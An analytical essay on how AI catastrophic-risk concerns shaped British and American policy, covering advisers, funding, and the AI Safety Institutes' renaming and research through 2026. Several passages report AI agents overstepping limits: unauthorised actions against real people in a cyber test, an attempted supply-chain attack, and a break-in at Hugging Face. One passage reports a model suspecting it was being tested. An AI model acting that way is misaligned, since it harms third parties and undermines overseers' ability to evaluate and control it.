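Political scientists have a more useful term for such a group, an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on international cooperation, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a practical aim. For AI safety, the value would be protecting humanity's future, and the causal belief would be that more capable systems could help people make weapons or could escape human control. The standard of evidence might be tests of what a model can do, and the aim would be to get governments to take the danger seriously.

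Haas thought that such groups gain influence when politicians are uncertain. A crisis convinces leaders that they do not understand a subject, and perhaps that they do not know what their own interests are. They ask specialists, who explain the causes, predict the effects of different policies and rule out some options. The politicians then choose from the remaining options. Some specialists take posts in ministries or advisory bodies, where their influence can outlast the crisis.

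Whether the AI safety community qualifies as an epistemic community is debatable. Haas required the experts to agree among themselves on how to test a claim, but he did not require outsiders to agree with them. He also expected members to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Whether the safety community would withdraw was hard to check in 2023, when many of its predictions were about systems that nobody had built.

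Disagreement among safety advocates is less of a problem for this argument. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with common rivals. Those warning about AI in 2023 were a similar mix of academics, charities linked to effective altruism and some of the executives building the technology.

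To demonstrate influence, Haas wanted researchers to identify a community's members and beliefs, trace their contacts with decision-makers, and work out which realistic alternatives they had prevented. He also wanted researchers to compare governments the community had reached with those it had not. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later work had focused on groups of scientists and on single cases. That focus makes it easy to overrate experts' influence, because researchers tend to pick experts who got their way.

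### The people around Sunak

British politicians had been hearing about catastrophic risks from AI for years. Ritchie and colleagues date the concern to around 2012, when companies such as London's DeepMind began to make impressive progress. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers. In 2019 Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". His government's 2021 AI strategy proposed some future work on catastrophic risks in a section at the end, but the warnings had barely changed the government's priorities.

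After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people building the technology warned Downing Street about it. For *The silent coup* in the New Statesman, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of officials, advisers and technologists, most of them anonymously. He reports that Henry de Zoete, who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, came to Downing Street in 2022. De Zoete told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models might pose. He then arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

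| Date | Contact | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or 2023 | De Zoete passes on the companies' warning and arranges a briefing | Dunn's interviews |
| After ChatGPT's release, exact date unclear | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, warns Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister | A person at the meeting, quoted by Dunn |
| Early 2023 | Altman meets Sunak and plays him a convincing deepfake of a voice | Dunn's interviews |
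| April 2023 | Nitarshan Rajkumar joins the technology department, where Michelle Donelan had recruited him | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Spring 2023 | Matt Clifford helps to design the Taskforce | TIME |
| 24 May 2023 | Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei meet Sunak | Official statement and later accounts |

Dunn's dates are a little uncertain, but if they are right, Sunak had met Altman, and his officials had probably heard the companies' warning, months before the 24 May meeting that Sunak remembers as the turning point. *Henry De Zoete*, an official UK government biography, dates De Zoete's work as the prime minister's AI adviser from 2023, though he had sat on the Cabinet Office's board since 2020. It credits him with leading the strategy that included the institute and the Bletchley summit.

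Few of the people in the table were campaigners. De Zoete came from Conservative politics and business. He advised Michael Gove at the education department and was digital director of Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain to leave the EU (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Dunn describes him as thrilled by AI's potential but concerned by its power. Clifford, according to TIME, was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms. The warning de Zoete brought to Downing Street came from executives, though he and Clifford may well have read the safety community's work.

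Rajkumar, the researcher whose influence Hogarth praised, may have arrived before April 2023, the date Hogarth gave. When he left in 2024, UKTN reported that he had advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years. The government created the department in February 2023, so he could have been advising officials before ChatGPT made the subject urgent. How worried he was about catastrophe when Donelan recruited him is unknown.

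Hinton's meeting with Burghart shows that an expert could try to interest officials in a subtler danger than the crude catastrophe they already feared. A former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about a "Terminator 2 scenario" in which chatbots ran amok and launched nuclear weapons. Hinton thought this a real risk but was more concerned about persuasion. He said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence could get people to do. He had limited success, since the institute's misuse team later concentrated on cyberattacks and weapons.

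The idea of a summit, which Sunak has presented as his own, may also have come from outside government. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three company heads argued in May that Britain could lead an international meeting on governing AI. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI. The executives may have influenced the timing and the emphasis on extreme risks more than the idea itself.

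### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, who had just resigned from Google so he could speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The May statement was much easier to sign than the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published in March. The letter called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and for new regulators and liability for harm. The statement was less specific, so an executive could support it without accepting a pause, and a minister could quote it without promising a law. Ian Hogarth signed the letter three months before he took charge of the Taskforce. Damian Collins, a Conservative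 MP, referred to it in the Commons when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

The government quickly used the experts' warning. On 31 May Hayward still described ministers as "keenly light touch" on AI. A week later they announced the summit and cited the warning. That October, ITPro Today wrote that policymakers were "in a state of panic" at the time of the announcement, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed. Sunak took up the language himself in his Royal Society speech. Heale (2023) reported in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that he spoke of "extinction" and of people losing control to a "superintelligence".

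The Center for AI Safety had helped to alarm the government and was soon working with it. On 7 September, 100 days after the statement, the Frontier AI Taskforce named the organisation as a partner and said that Dan Hendrycks and his team would help the taskforce reach the wider scientific community before the summit. The persuasion explanation predicts this pattern, in which one organisation influences both the politicians and the body they set up.

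But the statement came out after Sunak met the three executives, so it probably mattered more as public support for a view he had already begun to form in private. It would have been just as useful to a politician who wanted a summit for other reasons.

### RAND and the executive order

Most of the American evidence concerns Jason Matheny and the institutions he worked for. According to the U.S. Congress's *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence agencies, and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He then led White House policy on technology and national security. In July 2022 he became president of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that advises governments.

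RAND helped the White House with the executive order, and only the extent of its help is disputed. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's involvement days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico, whose reporting Cruz relied on, described "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains NIST's safety tasks and the rule that companies must report on their most powerful models.

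Even Politico's account does not identify who wrote the definition of a dual-use foundation model in Section 3, the passage that did most to define catastrophic risk. People who drafted the rules in Section 4 might easily have suggested the definition that went with them, but that is a guess.

Cruz also compared the order with evidence that Jeff Alstott, the director of RAND's technology and security policy centre, gave to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed it. He wrote that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations. RAND's drafts could explain the match, or Alstott may have already seen the plan, liked it and recommended it in public. Cruz was hostile to the administration, and much of his letter accuses it of using AI safety to control speech. He asked RAND to explain its role "in detail", which suggests that he did not have the drafts.

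Alstott was helping the British at the same time. On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it would work with him, his colleague Christopher Mouton and their RAND team on assessing risks from frontier AI. Advisers with access to both governments could be one reason the British scope paper and the American order singled out the same dangers. The partnership is the best evidence that the two documents had a common cause, but it is indirect, because the Taskforce described it as work on risk assessment, not on the wording of the summit agenda.

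RAND's funding is easier to trace than its influence. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats Politico's description of Matheny and Alstott as "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in the White House. It also reports that RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cruz put the figure at $16 million.

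Open Philanthropy's records show that the support continued after the order. Its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) describes $2.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which he split between a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Staff said Matheny's record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House had impressed them. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million for the centre that Alstott had led.

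Those two gifts came too late to influence the order, but an earlier one, in April 2023, came early enough. The foundation openly classed all this funding as work on potential risks from advanced AI. Its praise for Matheny suggests that it looked for people who already shared its concerns. If so, the money would have given them more staff and time to make their case, but would not have changed what they believed.

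### Ben Buchanan and the fellows

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government documents it had obtained under freedom of information law. While Matheny worked in the White House, between March 2021 and June 2022, he hired Ben Buchanan, then a senior staff member at CSET, to help with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and other outside bodies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan later became Biden's special adviser on AI.

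CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. The payments and the hiring are documented, but the claim that they influenced Buchanan's advice is an inference. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. The policy the Examiner connects most closely with Buchanan is the restriction of chip exports to China, which has little to do with the institutes' tests.

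The evidence about fellowships is thinner. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funds, places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Matheny sat on its board. Cruz wrote to several agencies that he had "reasonable concerns" that such fellows were shaping policy for the benefit of their organisations' funders. In his letter to RAND, he doesn't connect any fellow with a particular passage of the order. Fellows may have helped spread a way of thinking through the government, but it would be very hard to show that one of them changed the American institute's priorities.

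Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". His reply addresses a charge of divided loyalty, but the persuasion explanation doesn't depend on that charge, because an adviser can serve a president faithfully and still describe a problem much as former colleagues would. When Buchanan arrived, the senior staff included Matheny, who had hired him.

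A president's instructions can also begin with the staff who will carry them out. In CSIS's *Fireside Chat* (2024), an interviewer asked Buchanan about a study of AI's energy needs that Biden had ordered in his National Security Memorandum. Buchanan called it "the tasking that we gave to ourselves", then added that the president had given it to them. The same memorandum contained the American institute's most detailed instructions to test for catastrophic risks, though the energy study was unrelated to those risks.

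### Other sources of the same warning

Before ChatGPT, White House AI policy had a different emphasis, although Matheny and Buchanan already worked there. Buchanan told CSIS that the administration's first big public step on AI was probably the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document mostly about issues like discrimination and privacy. He credited it to Alondra Nelson's team in the White House science office. If Matheny's circle wanted to make catastrophe the main subject of AI policy, it had not succeeded by the time he left for RAND.

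British ministers called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment for humanity" in the UK government's founding paper for the institute. Haas thought shocks of this kind made politicians look for experts, so the release fits his theory. It is harder to tell whether ministers would have turned to catastrophic risk without the advocates. ChatGPT had been out for about four months when Sunak's government published its March 2023 white paper, in which it judged specific action on such models premature. In April the Taskforce still focused mainly on adoption, so ChatGPT alone had not changed the government's priorities. But by Dunn's dates, de Zoete and Altman had not changed them either, at least not at once.

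The European Union offers a rough version of the comparison Haas recommended. In June 2023, the month Sunak redirected the Taskforce, the European Parliament amended its AI law to make providers of general-purpose systems more open with the businesses that used them. Ritchie and colleagues recount that extra rules for models posing a systemic risk came later. So the same shock could prompt a first response that was not mainly about catastrophe. The comparison would be stronger if we knew how hard safety advocates had been lobbying in Brussels.

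Governments had their own reasons to worry about weapons and hacking. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress and led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It discussed keeping dual-use technology from China, and Biden restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. A security official with no interest in effective altruism could have asked for tests of AI's cyber abilities. Governments' concern about loss of control is much harder to explain this way, since the commission worried mainly about a race with a rival state. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency before he was involved in the executive order, so he could have formed his views on weapons there.

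Companies may also have persuaded leaders for reasons of their own. Cruz argued that the order protected powerful, established AI companies from competition. But the industry was divided. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained about the focus on safety. The official remembered him saying, "You're putting people off AI." Sunak took the advice of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic over Meta's, but we do not know how much he did so because he believed them and how much because their advice suited him.

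The results in Britain look more like what the executives wanted than what the campaigners asked for. Sunak held a summit, which the three company heads had suggested, and arranged voluntary testing, which they had accepted. His government met none of the March letter's demands. Researchers may have had more influence in the United States, where the order imposed a reporting duty on the companies. RAND reportedly did most of its drafting on the section that contains this duty.

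However, researchers and companies are hard to separate. On 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified to the Senate, Anthropic announced a trust to help oversee the company. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny was one of the trust's five members.

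## What changed in Britain after Sunak left office

Rishi Sunak lost the general election of July 2024 to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, but most of the institute's leaders stayed. Ian Hogarth remained chair, Ollie Ilott ran the institute for another year, and Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving kept senior technical posts. Starmer's government put economic growth first, so the change of government is a rough test of the leadership and recruitment explanations.

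### The first seven months

Starmer's government did not announce a new direction for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until February 2025, so the institute's work between the election and then is good evidence of what its staff wanted to do. On 23 August 2024, seven weeks after the election, AISI announced projects on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. The projects would focus on loss of control and cover models more advanced than any that existed at the time.

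These projects were only starting, though the staff may have planned them before the election. That autumn the institute also offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" AI safety, which covers the effects of AI on society, and worked with its American counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse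 team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and would assess frontier AI with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

In the same announcement, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on".

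The record partly supports them. Sunak had put bias in the institute's mandate, but it had barely reached the agenda. Despite the founding paper's promise to study it and the demonstration at Bletchley, no title on AISI's list from before the renaming is about bias. On the day of the announcement, the technology think tank ITIF (2025) similarly said that the focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks", and that the real news was that the institute would no longer commit to considering bias or disinformation.

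That commitment mattered to the critics. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that Sunak had given the institute these subjects and that it had invited grant applications on them, including on bias in transport and emergency services. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had seen the Bletchley agenda widen in 2023. After the government institute's remit narrowed, he mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI.

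Heidy Khlaaf had a different objection. She had led the Taskforce's early cyber work at Trail of Bits and was now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group. She welcomed the prospect of tests on military uses of AI, but feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would let such systems be approved before they were ready.

Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no answer when the article came out. Kyle (2025) answered that question on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said his department would address bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. He did not mention testing frontier models for bias, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the government would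 not do it.

Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed to be working on AI that escapes human control. This was a fair reading of the press release, which did not mention the subject, but Kyle raised it in Munich. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, as a warning that danger might come from the models themselves. Bengio had sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and the institute had coordinated the report's first edition.

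### Pressure from Washington

The renaming came at the end of the week of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Axios (2025) reported that the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) presented the institute's new role as part of an effort to align with Washington.

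Kyle could hardly have organised a joint team with the Home Office in the few days after Vance's speech. But President Trump had won the election in November and revoked Biden's AI order in January, so ministers had had time to anticipate what his administration would like. They also seem to have considered Trump's wishes on AI legislation. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* relays a Guardian report, based on anonymous Labour sources, that the government was delaying its promised AI law until at least the summer to please him.

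The best evidence of American influence is the promise that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute had published nothing on the subject, but Trump's supporters had accused AI safety researchers of promoting censorship, and Ted Cruz had made the same charge against Biden's order. The promise makes most sense as an attempt to reassure these critics.

Rachovitsa argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain made a "sharp turn" to match American priorities. She reports that the two countries also proposed a new name for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but failed to get it adopted. By February 2026, however, the group was calling itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

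American pressure can explain the new name and the disclaimer about bias and speech better than it can the research. Britain kept working on loss of control after Vance mocked such concerns in Paris, and expanded that work over the following year.

### The research before and after

In May 2025 AISI published a research agenda covering six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The table compares AISI's listed publications from before and after the renaming.

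| Area | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests of leading models, May 2024 | Two studies of AI tools for biology, October 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | Tests of leading models, May 2024 | Simulated attacks on whole networks and tests of several new models, 2026 |
| Loss of control | Tests of AI agents, May 2024; safety-case projects, August 2024 | Benchmark for self-copying, spring 2025; benchmark for escaping a sealed test environment, March 2026 |
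| Alignment | No separate publication | Tests of Anthropic's models, November 2025; grants to 60 projects, February 2026 |
| Human influence | Study of whether people want human-like AI, September 2024 | Studies of voters' use of chatbots, persuasion, flattery and whether AI systems admit to being AI, 2025–26 |
| Societal effects | Call for grants, October 2024 | Grants to 20 projects, April 2025; pilot study of productivity at work, February 2026 |
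| Crime | None | Work on child sexual abuse images, December 2025; tests of help with fraud, early 2026 |

Alignment work grew the most, as the recruitment explanation predicts, since alignment was Irving's field before he joined. By February 2026 the institute's Alignment Project had £27 million for outside researchers. Part of that money came from partners, including Anthropic and the Canadian safety institute, so the total does not measure the British government's own priorities. Still, ministers could easily have refused the project if they had wanted to narrow the institute to crime and weapons.

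The work on crime fits the leadership explanation just as well. Kyle ordered a criminal misuse team, and within about a year the institute had published research on both crimes he named. He also told staff to test models from any country. By July 2026 they had compared the hacking skills of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed Western models, and assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the American institute.

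The societal work is the hardest to judge. Rachovitsa notes that the institute replaced "societal impacts" with the "obscure" phrase "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes. She thinks the 2025 agenda leaves little room for research on society or human influence. The publications since then do not support that prediction. The institute's persuasion study appeared in *Science*, and its blog has carried four articles in the human influence category since the renaming, compared with one before, although it has also published much more overall. Researchers now ask different questions, such as whether chatbots mislead voters or flatter users. Her criticism is right about fairness, because no title on the list since the renaming is about discrimination.

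Work on one danger can also lead to work on another. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software the target relies on). The incident in their own tests gave staff a reason to study the problem even if they had no long-standing fear of runaway AI. That makes it harder to treat the growth of control research as a sign of the recruits' beliefs.

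### Staff and money

AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had more than 30 by May, shortly before the election. It now has more than 100 technical staff. Its total staff, including policy and operations, grew "from dozens to hundreds" in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, a notice about a manager leaving the institute.

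On these figures, even if none of the early researchers had left, roughly two-thirds of today's technical staff must have joined after May 2024, nearly all of them under Labour. This makes it harder to argue that the agenda lasted because the early staff stayed. If the early recruits kept the agenda going, they did so largely by choosing and directing the people who came after them.

Funding is harder to compare because the £100 million that Sunak's government initially gave the Taskforce in 2023 was not an annual budget, whereas the institute now reports £66 million for each financial year. At that rate, it would spend the original sum in about eighteen months. Labour clearly did not try to weaken the institute by underfunding it, which would have drawn less attention than closing it.

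### From the institute to Downing Street, and back

On 15 August 2025 the UK government (2025) announced that Leung would be Starmer's AI adviser. She would report directly to him and to Kyle, and divide her time between Downing Street and the institute, where she was chief technology officer. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that she was replacing Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. Clifford, who had advised Starmer before her, was one of the Bletchley summit's organisers.

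Leung's appointment matters to the recruitment explanation because of her background. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she helped found GovAI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Less than two years after joining the British institute, she was advising a prime minister who had not originally hired her. When the institute published a report on AI trends that December, the UK government quoted her under both her titles.

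Leung's promotion came too late to explain why the agenda survived the election. By August 2025, Kyle had renamed the institute and endorsed its work on human control, and its staff had published their research agenda. Leung could have protected the work after that, or encouraged Starmer to support more of it, but nobody has published her advice.

Ilott, the institute's founding director, was promoted in the same month. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists AI opportunities and the institute among his new responsibilities, so he now oversaw his old organisation from the department. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been head of AI at GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont was an official with years in government rather than a recruit from the safety community, and the institute awarded its alignment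 grants while he was in charge.

Henry de Zoete stopped being the prime minister's AI adviser in July 2024 and joined the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In March 2026 Starmer's government brought him back as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, as Trendall reported. In August, a month after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) announced his appointment and that of Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer.

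Burnikell has worked there since before the Taskforce became the institute. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* describes him as the Taskforce's head of safety, and later as the deputy director who set the institute's research strategy. He came from the civil service, where he had worked on the pandemic and on housing Ukrainian refugees. Officials like him may therefore be responsible for some of the continuity that seems to come from outside recruits.

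Leung has since left the Downing Street post. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute was describing her as its vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a newer body than the taskforce Hogarth led.

### Burnham's call for human control

Burnham took office in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, described the incoming prime minister as facing pressing problems at home, including the cost of living and long waits for data centres to connect to the electricity grid. They did not suggest that he was particularly worried about AI catastrophe.

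Four months later Burnham had made human control of AI the centre of his policy. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree that people will always keep control of AI systems. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree when Britain chairs it in 2027. Developers would have to be open about risks, let independent experts check them, and make systems that people can understand and stop. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

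He was unusually frank about where the idea came from, saying that conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies over the previous few days had made him think AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman. All three had met Sunak in May 2023.

De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) set out the institute's warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Burnham asked them to publish on the day he spoke. In the passages that Faisal (2026) quotes in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. They believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They also reported that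 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of test runs.

This is the clearest case in either country of an institute influencing its political leader, and it closely fits the persuasion explanation. According to Dunn, de Zoete had brought the AI companies' warnings to Sunak's government. Now, as head of the institute, he signed a similar warning to Burnham.

The letter probably did not start the policy, because it is dated only one day before the announcement, and a Cabinet committee and a G20 proposal take longer than that to design. Officials must have begun work earlier, perhaps after the same people had briefed Burnham in private. Burnham also had reasons for alarm that Starmer did not have in 2024, and these may have helped persuade him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports his statement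 that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. AISI's *Technical primer*, also published on 30 November, describes companies already using AI agents to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models.

### Why the work might have lasted anyway

Starmer inherited partnerships as well as a team of researchers. At Bletchley, companies had promised Britain access to new models, and the institute had a testing partnership with the United States and was coordinating an international scientific report. If the new government had closed the programme, it would have had to explain itself to all of these partners. It would also have lost benefits that a prime minister could want even without fearing catastrophe. Cavanaugh and Singer argue that early access to models helps national security and economic growth, and they count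 more than 12,500 jobs in the AI assurance industry that has grown up around the institute.

Labour also kept Sunak's voluntary arrangement with the companies. In a September 2026 letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. She wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the companies could withdraw their cooperation, both governments had a reason to keep the institute on the kind of technical testing that companies already accepted.

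The change of government is an even weaker test because the word "security" can cover nearly everything the institute did before. Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting systems from outside attackers, which would exclude a model that acts against its own developers' wishes. Kyle used the word more broadly, counting the models themselves as a possible source of danger. Under his definition, the staff could continue their research on self-copying and deception without defying anyone, while a minister could tell Washington that Britain had moved on from safety.

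A harder test would be a prime minister who wanted the catastrophic-risk work to stop, and Britain has not had one since the institute opened. Staff made the changes Kyle ordered in 2025, but he did not ask them to give up the research they cared about most.

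## What changed in the United States after Biden left office

Donald Trump came much closer than any British prime minister to wanting the catastrophic-risk work to stop. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's executive order. This removed NIST's deadlines and the definition of dangerous AI on which the American institute had based its first guidelines. Three days later Trump told officials to find any agency actions taken under the order that might hold back American AI, and to suspend or rescind them. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it without the order.

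### The first months under Trump

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. It is unclear how many researchers from her time stayed after she left. The institute took no part in that month's Paris summit. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the institute had been "bracing for changes" since Trump took office.

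In March, WIRED reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement for outside members of the institute's research consortium. The new version no longer asked them to work on AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and instead asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". This is the closest thing on record to an instruction to drop the old vocabulary. The agreement applied to partners rather than staff, but staff almost certainly understood the message. Removing fairness from the agreement probably made little difference to the research, because the institute had already left bias out of its main guidelines under Biden.

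Biden, his executive order and the institute's director under him had all gone by the end of February. Work that stopped after the change of government therefore cannot distinguish the leadership explanation from the recruitment explanation, since both predict that it would stop. Work that continued is more useful for telling them apart.

### Lutnick's reasons for the new name

On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint didn't fit the institute very well, since its guidelines were voluntary and it had never regulated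 anyone.

Lutnick had sounded friendlier a week earlier, on 27 May. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him at an awards ceremony that day, where he said that people wanted a place to go with the question "Is this a safe model?", though the government would not regulate the answer. Two days later, Axios reported that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. "Safety" therefore seems to have been dropped from the name in the last few days before the announcement.

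Lutnick gave the institute six tasks. It would develop guidelines and voluntary standards for security, make testing agreements with companies, and compare American AI with that of adversaries. It would also look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign systems, coordinate with the defence and intelligence agencies, and oppose "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. Its national security tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks", a phrase still in its instructions.

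Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, writing for a campaign group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said that the institute's "core mission" continued under a new name.

Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 required tests for four abilities. Lutnick kept two of them, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, but didn't mention the other two, malicious behaviour by AI acting on its own and the use of AI to build more such AI. At least on paper, then, MacKenzie was right about misuse and Carvao was right about loss of control.

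The word "demonstrable" probably contributed to this. It excluded the "hypothetical risks" that had come up in the dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment, and in June 2025 a runaway AI system was easy to call hypothetical. But more risks become demonstrable as AI improves, so Lutnick's instruction did not permanently rule out studying runaway AI.

The White House left more room for safety work in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It gave the institute the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and asked it to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. It wanted NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. But it also proposed research on controlling AI systems, led by the Defense Department's research agency with the institute's help. The plan's section on AI incidents led to a NIST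 workshop in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. The resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), includes "unintended actions" among the harms it examines.

### Who ran the institute

Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes how unstable the leadership became. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI he studied whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, a central problem for people who worry about losing control of AI.

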